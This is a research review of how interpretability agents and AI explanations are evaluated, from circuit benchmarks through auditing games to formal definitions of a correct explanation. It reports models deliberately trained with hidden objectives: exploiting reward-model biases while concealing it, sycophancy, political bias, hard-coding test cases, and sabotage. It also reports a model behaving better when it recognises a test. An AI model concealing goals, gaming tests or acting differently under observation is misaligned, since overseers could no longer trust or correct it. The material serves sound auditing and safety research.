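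Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the testing stage, so that the first guess became the answer. The description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude, from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini, and by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Testing therefore helped, but most of the score came from good first guesses. A correct description gets the same score whether the agent tested it or only guessed it, but testing gives us much more reason to trust a description when there is no reference to compare it with.

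Khan and colleagues then tested the agents on a circuit that nobody had planted. Meta's Llama-3-8B uses this circuit to add three numbers, and other researchers had located it in 2025. It has ten components, including attention heads that carry the numbers to the last position. It also includes some decoys, heads that seem to contain the answer when their output is converted directly into words, but intervening on them makes little difference. Khan's team ran their own interventions to decide what each component does, and three people rated the agents' descriptions.

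| Underlying model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the highest description score on the planted circuits but did by far the worst here. It often treated a component that merely correlated with the answer as one that helped produce it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but a difference this large suggests that the planted circuits didn't test whether an agent can resist misleading evidence. Small networks trained to follow a program may contain few such misleading components.

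### Published circuits as the answer key

The experiments in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used circuits from six earlier studies, all in naturally trained models. They include the indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small and a Pythia model, and a LLaMA-7B circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, examined each component with about 14 calls to standard tools. Claude then grouped the components by function. GPT-5, as judge, matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper.

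The agent's results were fairly close to the published ones, but no better overall than those of a much simpler *one-shot* system, in which the same Claude model received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The agent had designed prompts to test whether its hypotheses held in new situations, such as sentences about companies instead of people, but this didn't count toward its scores.

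The matching test is also easy to pass by chance when a paper describes only a few roles. The circuit for comparing numbers has two groups of components, so an explanation matched to one of them at random would be right half the time.

Some of the published labels were doubtful. An earlier study had called one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. The team therefore ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head more cautiously would lose points for disagreeing with the study, although someone could defend the label by saying that the head often attends to the previous token, or does so when it matters for the task.

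The other problem is that the answers are public. When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5 could also recall the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, and its score wasn't perfect. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude didn't claim to know the paper but could still guess a similar algorithm.

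To find out whether Claude was using its memory, the team corrupted the experimental results. For each result, they made a randomly shuffled copy and gave Claude the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

Both systems' scores on the indirect-object task hardly changed at low noise levels but got much worse once the noise level $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so they were using the evidence. If Claude had relied entirely on memory, it should have done equally well at every noise level.

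That could be a sign of memory, but the correct name may also still be detectable after mixing. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the correct name in every prompt, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. After mixing, the correct name still gets about 28%. A random token gets about 63%, but it is a different token each time, so someone who compared ten prompts could still spot the name. Claude had learned the published roles together with the heads' numbers, so a more direct test of memory would be to renumber the heads and see whether the score falls.

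### Scoring groups by swapping weights

The team also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, then giving one head the other's weights shouldn't change the model's output much. They made two swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanged the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and the other exchanged the weights that determine what it copies. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

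$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{attend}}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{copy}}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's next-word probabilities.

A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its *silhouette score* is

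$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.3, the score is about 0.67. If the distances are reversed, it is about −0.67. The table shows the average scores for five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
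| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groupings always scored higher than random ones, so the score reflects something that human researchers had noticed. The AI systems' groupings usually scored in between, although their best groupings of the acronym heads scored 0.30, higher than the published one. Groupings that scored well tended to agree with the published ones. The rank correlation between score and agreement was 0.74 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 on three other circuits, but only 0.03 for indirect objects in Pythia.

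Even the published groups scored at most 0.21 out of 1. Human researchers may have grouped some heads badly, but the swap may also be too strict a test. Two heads in different layers could do the same job but read different directions in the residual stream, so swapping their weights would break both.

The score measures only how well the agent groups components. An agent that correctly grouped the name-mover heads would get the same score whether it said they copy names or detect verbs. The team presents the score as a proof of concept. It could help someone choose between several runs of an agent, but not check whether the agent's descriptions are true.

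### Searching for a planted objective

Some agents look for a problem in a model's behaviour instead of explaining a circuit. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an influential version in 2025, and three of the four human teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from the previous section. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditor wins only by finding the objective that connects these odd behaviors.

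People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An agent can start again with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can run it many times and measure whether a tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so both rates may be lower on a new target.

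A search tool for the training data and tools for reading the model's internals were both important to those wins. But the main internal tool was a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the agents failed when they used an autoencoder trained on other text. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as another way to search for the planted documents.

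Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes a study that repeated the game with natural language autoencoders. Both these and a sparse autoencoder were trained only on general text. The summary reports that agents with no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% of the time without it. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the verbalizer described this as exploiting a known bias.

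This is a clear improvement, though even the better agents failed at least 85% of the time. Some of the information may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the target's activations. The verbalizer mainly helped agents see what the odd habits had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the test.

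Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. Two researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They had also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the studied model's internals, because an earlier grader had missed such evidence. The rule is reasonable, but it helps the agents that had the verbalizer more than the others. A separate set of hand-graded reports would show how well the final grader works on reports that weren't used to design it.

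### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

Testing a tool on one model doesn't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and then using either a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the model from admitting to it.

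The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses matched the planted behaviour. The table gives the agent's success rate over all 56 models.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
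| Many automatically written openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written conversations in which the target plays the user | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Answers from a target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only the target's text. Of the tools in the table, only honesty steering uses the target's internals, and it made the agent worse because the steered model often confessed to things it didn't do. Sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate activation directly into word probabilities, helped little on any type of target. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, did better, beating ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

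The value of the internal tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The next table shows the average effect of all five.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against admitting it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

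The losses may be partly due to chance. The agent with no extra tools made 224 attempts in each row, so its rate could easily be off by two or three points. Still, the results show no gain on the harder targets. Testing only the easiest targets would have suggested that internal tools help.

In one of the successes, the target was sceptical about AI regulation. Without extra tools, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the text-only tools.

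A tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, the agent ignored a useful tool or followed a false lead. The low scores therefore partly reflect the limits of the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same features.

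### Why a planted behaviour is easier to score

The people who trained a model to flatter its users know that it does this and can describe the behavior in one sentence. A grader only has to decide whether the agent's guess means the same thing. Nobody has to say which activations cause the flattery, how much detail a description of them needs, or which other explanations would be equally good.

An auditing score doesn't test whether an explanation of the model's internals is correct. Suppose a verbalizer's output falsely describes the user as a novelist who loves praise. An agent might read this, ask the model to review a bad novel, and discover that the model flatters users, so it would succeed because of a false explanation. Another agent could receive an accurate description of an attention head and fail because it didn't come up with a useful next question. The score is the right test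 of whether a tool is useful for auditing, but to find out whether the tool's output is true, we have to check the output itself.

The scoring allows ten guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so an agent can cover many common problems, such as flattery and bias, without being sure of any. The original Llama model also had habits that nobody planted, so the grader could mark an agent wrong for reporting a real problem.

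Testing some models with nothing planted in them would show how often auditors raise false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an auditing agent had to pick out models trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but an auditor who flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The three models also hadn't learned to hide their sabotage.

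An agent that can find planted behaviours may still miss problems that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations. An unwanted tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely and harder to find.

### When the target, explainer and judge are all AI systems

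In the auditing test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target was a version of Claude, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, and other Claude models served as auditor and grader. People had planted the objective, so there was still a fixed answer to check against. Without such an answer, a judge's approval is weaker evidence the less independent the judge is of the explainer.

A model that checks another model's explanation may not be independent if both were trained on the same data. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 come from different companies, but both could have learned the published indirect-object circuit from the same paper, and GPT-5 might approve Claude's explanation for that reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided a version of this problem by choosing an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that hadn't learned about the original game. Finding such an auditor gets harder over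 time, since later models may learn from the published benchmarks and their answers.

Models can also make the same mistakes for reasons that are harder to trace. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong explanations. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 1% of wrong explanations, but if they always make the same errors, both will accept 10% and the second judge adds nothing. Taking the lower of their two scores therefore helps only to the extent that they make different errors. Researchers can measure the overlap by counting how often both judges accept the same wrong explanation in cases where the correct one is known.

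A judge may also prefer explanations written by its own model. AgenticInterpBench provides a small test of this because its two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, also wrote explanations. Each judge accepted more of its own task descriptions than the other judge did: 73% against 67% for GPT-5.4's descriptions, and 90% against 85% for Gemini's. Both judges accepted 77% of Claude's. The gaps amount to four or five tasks out of 84 and didn't change the ranking. GPT-5.4 also judged its own component descriptions more harshly than Gemini did. But both judges had a reference answer, which limits how far a preference can affect the score. Without one, they would have to rely more on how convincing an explanation sounds.

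The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion, such as the result of an intervention. Khan and colleagues recommend accepting an agent's explanation only after it passes a causal test, and keeping failed or unfinished experiments visible to human reviewers. This matters because a fluent summary of a failed experiment can look much like a summary of a successful one.

The target model can also affect the results if it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-2 small can't meaningfully do this, but current models sometimes can. Anthropic reports that verbalizer explanations showed signs of this awareness on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations with Claude. The percentages are meaningful only as a comparison, but they suggest that the model's internal state differs between the two settings. An agent that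 collects activations only during tests could explain all of them correctly and still be wrong about how the model works in ordinary use.

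## What a formal framework would have to define

Each test described so far leaves choices to whoever runs it, such as which sentences to use and what to put in place of an activation. Two careful researchers can therefore disagree about an explanation without either making a mistake. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", although causal abstraction is one candidate.

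A formal framework would have to define the ten things below before "this explanation is correct" could be definitely true or false. The list is our own synthesis, and none of the proposals discussed here covers all of it.

1. *The object explained.* The claim might be about a head's weights, about what the head does inside the whole model, or about a circuit.
2. *The language of claims.* Each sentence needs truth conditions, which state what the network would have to be like for the sentence to be true.
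3. *The inputs covered.* A claim about fifteen templates is weaker than a claim about English.
4. *The interventions allowed.* These include what replaces the original activation and whether the rest of the network may react.
5. *The permitted alignment maps.* If any function can translate activations into the explanation's terms, almost any explanation will fit.
6. *The error measure and tolerance.* Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake and how many are acceptable.
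7. *Sameness.* Two explanations in different words may or may not make the same claim.
8. *Cost and reader.* An explanation has a maximum length and a person or program that has to be able to use it.
9. *The evidence required.* This includes how often the procedure may approve a false claim.
10. *The independence of the judge.* A judge who learned the answer from the same source as the explainer adds little.

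The first eight determine what the claim means. A claim can be true before there is good evidence for it, so the last two determine when someone is justified in asserting it.

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the object of an explanation as a hypothesis, because the obvious unit can be the wrong one. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network can find different features, though the subspaces those features occupy stay much the same.

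### One sentence under different settings

The example in the table is the sentence "this head copies the name that has not been repeated", used to describe a name-mover head in GPT-2 small. Each row of the table changes one item and gives two settings that a reasonable person might choose.

| Item | True (or accepted) if | False (or not accepted) if |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The claim covers the head together with the earlier heads that direct its attention | It covers only the head's own weights, which copy whichever name the head attends to |
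| Language | "The name that has not been repeated" only identifies which name the head copies | The phrase also describes the signal the head receives, which is mostly about a position |
| Inputs | Wang and colleagues' templates | Sentences in which both names occur twice, so that there is no such name |
| Interventions | We change only what the head sends directly to the output | We knock out the head and expect a different answer, although backup heads can take over |
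| Maps | The model's own output matrix translates the head's output into words | Each name must have its own coordinate, which is unlikely |
| Tolerance | The copied name must be among the top five tokens 95% of the time | The head must copy nothing else, although attention gives every earlier token some weight |
| Sameness | Rules that agree on every template count as one rule | "Not repeated" and "not the subject of the last clause" count as different rules, and the second fits longer sentences better |
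| Reader | A newcomer wants to follow the example | An engineer wants to predict what removing the head will do |
| Evidence | A good score on 100 prompts is enough | The claim needs a certificate with a fixed error rate |
| Judge | A model that has read the original paper may approve it | The judge must work only from new experiments, which nobody has run |

Biologists have faced the problem listed in the row on interventions. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain area disrupted the birds' song immediately, but permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. Whether the bird "needs" the area therefore depends on the experiment. Attention heads are similar. When one is missing, later components compensate to a degree that varies with the input.

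With most of the items settled, the sentence might become: "At least 95% of the time on the original templates, the name that occurs once scores higher than the name that occurs twice when we read this head's direct contribution at the last token through the model's output matrix." A program could check this sentence, and a certificate could limit the risk of asserting it wrongly, but the sentence no longer describes how the head finds the name.

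### Four axioms

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that settles several of these items. The definition borrows from program analysis, where engineers often replace exact values with simpler ones. To check that a program never outputs a negative number, for instance, they may only need to track the sign of each variable.

They treat the network $t$ and its explanation $h$ as two programs with the same number of steps. An *abstraction* function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activation after step $i$ into the explanation's terms, and a *concretization* function $\gamma_i$ translates back. For an input $x$, let $u_i$ be the network's activation after step $i$, and let $v_i$ be the explanation's value after the same step. Let $h_i$ be step $i$ of the explanation, and let $t_{>i}$ be the rest of the network. The four axioms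 are:

1. $\alpha_i(u_i) = v_i$. The explanation, run from the start, gives the value that we read from the network.
2. $\alpha_i(u_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(u_{i-1}))$. Each step of the explanation is right when it starts from the network's own previous activation.
3. $t_{>i}(\gamma_i(v_i)) = t(x)$. If we write the explanation's value into the network, the final answer stays the same.
4. $t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(u_{i-1})))) = t(x)$. The answer also stays the same if we replace only one step.

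Each equation must hold at every step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over a chosen distribution of inputs. The axioms about single steps aren't enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each problem has ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables. The model classifies each problem by whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true, and it got 99.76% of the test problems right.

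According to the explanation, the first layer collects the two parts of each clause and stores them at the clause's second variable. In the second layer, 34 neurons then check possible assignments to the five variables (there are 32 in total). If any of these neurons is active enough, the model answers "satisfiable".

They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron will be active if any assignment on its list works. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table shows the highest error rates consistent with the test data at 95% confidence.

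| Part of the explanation | Error in predicting the network's internal values | Error in the final answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses, ignoring the order within each | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Clauses, with the order | 84.9% | Not applicable |
| Neurons, as decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, as lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The 0.004% comes from a perfect match on 80,000 problems. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the probability of no mismatches is $(1-\varepsilon)^{80{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0000374, or 0.004%.

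The first two rows describe the same explanation of the same layer and differ only in whether "A or B" counts as equal to "B or A". Ignoring the order is reasonable here because the order doesn't affect a clause's meaning and the second layer hardly responds to it.

The choice was harder for a network that adds numbers modulo 113, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. Its explanation uses continuous quantities, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two of them were close enough to count as equal. They found no mismatches when they treated values with the same later effects as equal. When they rounded to one decimal place instead, the error bound for one step was 100%. They acknowledge that the first criterion weakens the axioms as a check on what happens inside the network.

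In the 2-SAT model, the lists are worse than the trees at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the final answer. One likely reason is that if the lists together cover all 32 assignments, they solve every problem correctly, regardless of what the neurons do. The definition applies a single $\varepsilon$ to all four axioms, so it ranks the trees first, even though someone who only wanted to predict the model's answers would choose the lists.

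The results also depend on $\gamma$. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as "on" above 0.5 but set it to 2 when they replaced its value. Without this boost, the error in the final answer was 24.9% for the trees and 13.5% for the lists.

The axioms don't restrict $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, so they have the same problem that flexible maps cause for causal abstraction. The earlier network adds $b$ and $c$ first, and its hidden units store $a$, $b+c$ and an unused copy of $b$. The wrong explanation, that it adds $a$ and $b$ first, can satisfy all four axioms with no error. $\alpha$ can add the first and third units to get $a+b$, and subtract the third from the second to get $c$. For the input (1, 2, 3), this gives $a+b=3$ and $c=3$, as the explanation predicts. $\gamma$ can then turn these values into the activation for the input (3, 0, 3), whose units are 3, 3 and 0. The network outputs 6, which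 is correct, and the same method works for every other input.

Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and the example shows that their caution is justified. They also suggest two stricter axioms for future work. One would require that a compiler can turn the explanation back into a network with exactly the same weights. The program behind a Tracr network meets this requirement by construction, but it is hard to see how a short explanation of GPT-2 small could.

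### An explanation for someone, and for a purpose

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) starts with whether a person can understand an explanation, which the axioms don't determine. It defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and a purpose. A model is explainable if some representation of it is accurate, the audience can understand the language, and the explanation achieves its purpose.

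An explanation of this kind consists of *annotations*. Each one contains a reference to part of the model, a hypothesis about what that part does, and evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence is adequate if the audience accepts the method behind it. Separating the hypothesis from the evidence makes one explanation useful to different readers. For example, a patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist can check the clinical trials.

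An explanation has to annotate how a model's parts combine, as well as the parts themselves. If one part calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure, the reader also needs to know whether the model adds the risks or multiplies them. Merry and colleagues therefore require *structural coverage*, an annotation for every part, and *compositional coverage*, an annotation for every way the parts combine.

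A regression with five inputs easily meets both requirements. With 10,000 inputs, one can still annotate each coefficient, but from "all 10,000 contributions add up" the reader learns only that the model is linear. A regression this large may be explainable if its inputs fall into meaningful groups, but probably isn't otherwise.

Their full example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The explanation has 17 annotations: one for each of 12 predictors, four for groups of predictors, and one for the whole model. The annotation for age is that each extra year raises the risk by about 7–8%, and the evidence for it is the model's coefficient for age.

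A transformer is much harder to annotate because its internal parts don't come with names like "age". Merry and colleagues think that most dense neural networks fail their test. They calculate that even a network with 37 nodes and 336 connections has about $10^{101}$ sets of connections to search for meaningful parts. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a search doesn't have to try every set, and automatic circuit searches don't. Similarly, a deck of cards has about $10^{68}$ possible orders, but a person can sort one in a few minutes.

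A more serious weakness is that Merry and colleagues' account relies on what an audience accepts. Researchers once accepted the misleading labels on BERT's neurons, for example. Merry and colleagues list accuracy as a separate requirement, but they let the audience decide how to check it, so their account needs a stricter test, something like the axioms. They also say that their account doesn't measure how good or useful an explanation is, or the resources needed to produce it.

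### What the proposals leave open

The table compares these two proposals with causal abstraction, causal scrubbing, the certificates for circuit claims, and surprise accounting. "Set" means the proposal supplies a rule, "chosen" means its user has to decide, and "open" means the proposal has no answer.

| Item | Causal abstraction | Causal scrubbing | Four axioms | Audience and purpose | Certificates | Surprise accounting |
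|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and inputs | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| Truth conditions | Set | Set | Set | Chosen | Chosen | Open |
| Interventions | Set | Set | Set | Chosen | Chosen | Not used |
| Limits on maps | Open | Open | Open | Open | Not needed for claims about swaps | Not used |
| Error measure | Set | Set | Set | Open | Chosen | Set |
| Tolerance | Open | Open | Chosen | Open | Chosen | Set |
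| Sameness | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Length | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Set |
| Reader | Open | Open | Open | Chosen | Open | Open |
| Error rate of the evidence | Open | Open | Set | Chosen | Set | Open |
| Judge | A program | A program | A program | The audience | A program | Open |

Even a "set" entry can be incomplete. Palumbo and colleagues object that interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for causal abstraction, doesn't directly check whether the network's internal values match the explanation's. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, but criticises its yes-or-no definition because explanations can be partly right. It suggests using distances between the network's numerical values. This would help with partial explanations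 and could help decide when two explanations are close enough to count as the same.

A program can calculate most of these scores, but it can't check whether the formal claim means the same as the English sentence people will repeat. For example, someone might prove a claim about scores at the last token but then say that the head "looks for the other person".

### When a model "believes" something

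The gap between formal claims and English is widest for words about minds, as in "the model believes it is being tested". Whether this is true matters to developers in practice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in late 2025, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

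There are at least three things that "believes" could mean here:

- *Evidence*: the model has an internal state that grows stronger with signs of a test and weaker with good evidence against one.
- *Action*: the state changes what the model does in a way that suits its goals.
- *Report*: the model uses the state to answer when someone asks whether this is a test.

A model could satisfy some of these conditions without the others, just as replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed what Claude reported but not the language it wrote in. A model might deny that it is being tested while another internal state makes it behave as if it were. The claim that the model believes it is being tested would then be true if belief is defined by action and false if it is defined by report. A framework has to specify which meaning it uses or replace the claim with separate ones.

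The result for Sonnet 4.5 is mainly evidence about action, and it has other possible explanations. The direction might represent "this prompt looks artificial" or "someone expects an ethical answer". It might also promote good behaviour directly, without representing anything about tests.

A better experiment would give the model a reason to fail tests. Strengthening the direction should then make the model do worse if the direction represents "this is a test", but still make it do better if the direction just promotes good behaviour. Even with a clear result, we wouldn't know how many such predictions have to succeed before "believes" is the right word, and researchers haven't agreed on an answer.

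### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Google DeepMind's team would probably not want to wait for an answer. It has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress towards making AI safe. In the Sonnet case, the test was whether the direction repaired a broken safety evaluation. Nanda (2025) adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods.

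The team changed its approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features. Some new designs improved this score, but the team couldn't tell what a lower error meant for understanding unless the error reached zero. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

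Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that research should be judged by its uses. They call a finding actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They ask how precisely the researcher has specified the action and how well it has been tested. They also argue that methods should be compared with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not just with other interpretability methods.

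On this view, much of the list of ten items is unnecessary. If two explanations both help an engineer fix a fault, nobody has to decide whether they are the same. Practical tests can also expose a bad measure, as they did with the autoencoder scores. Making a formal definition precise doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is itself evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

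They still need some definitions, however. One of their criteria is that changing the parts named in an explanation should have the predicted effect and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. To apply it, someone has to specify the object, the inputs and the interventions. They also accept that exploratory research can be valuable before anyone knows what to do with it.

The main objection to the pragmatic view is that success on known tasks doesn't show that an explanation is true in other situations. For example, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that operated live websites and had to choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of cases, the model invented an action that wasn't on the list. A probe could often predict this before the model had written anything, and steering along a probe direction corrected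 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Over 1,000 typical actions, that would mean about 277 corrections and 47 new mistakes.

The 85% result is a success by a practical standard, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents the model's decision to invent an action. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, so the direction was partly tied to the format. When Aghzal and colleagues adjusted the attention heads and MLPs that seemed responsible, they corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. They describe their explanation as partial.

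In this example, a second practical test exposed the problem. Some important claims, such as "this model would not sabotage its developers if it had the chance", have no such test yet. A true explanation and a false one could be equally useful on every task available today, just as two rules for the Mary sentence agree on every template. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the ones that score well will survive, whether or not they produce understanding.

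The team at Google DeepMind doesn't claim that ambitious research is useless. Its approach is clearly reasonable for the web agent, because anyone can count how many actions the steering corrects. The claim about sabotage has no comparable measure, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to say beforehand what would make it false. That means settling the items on the list for at least that claim.
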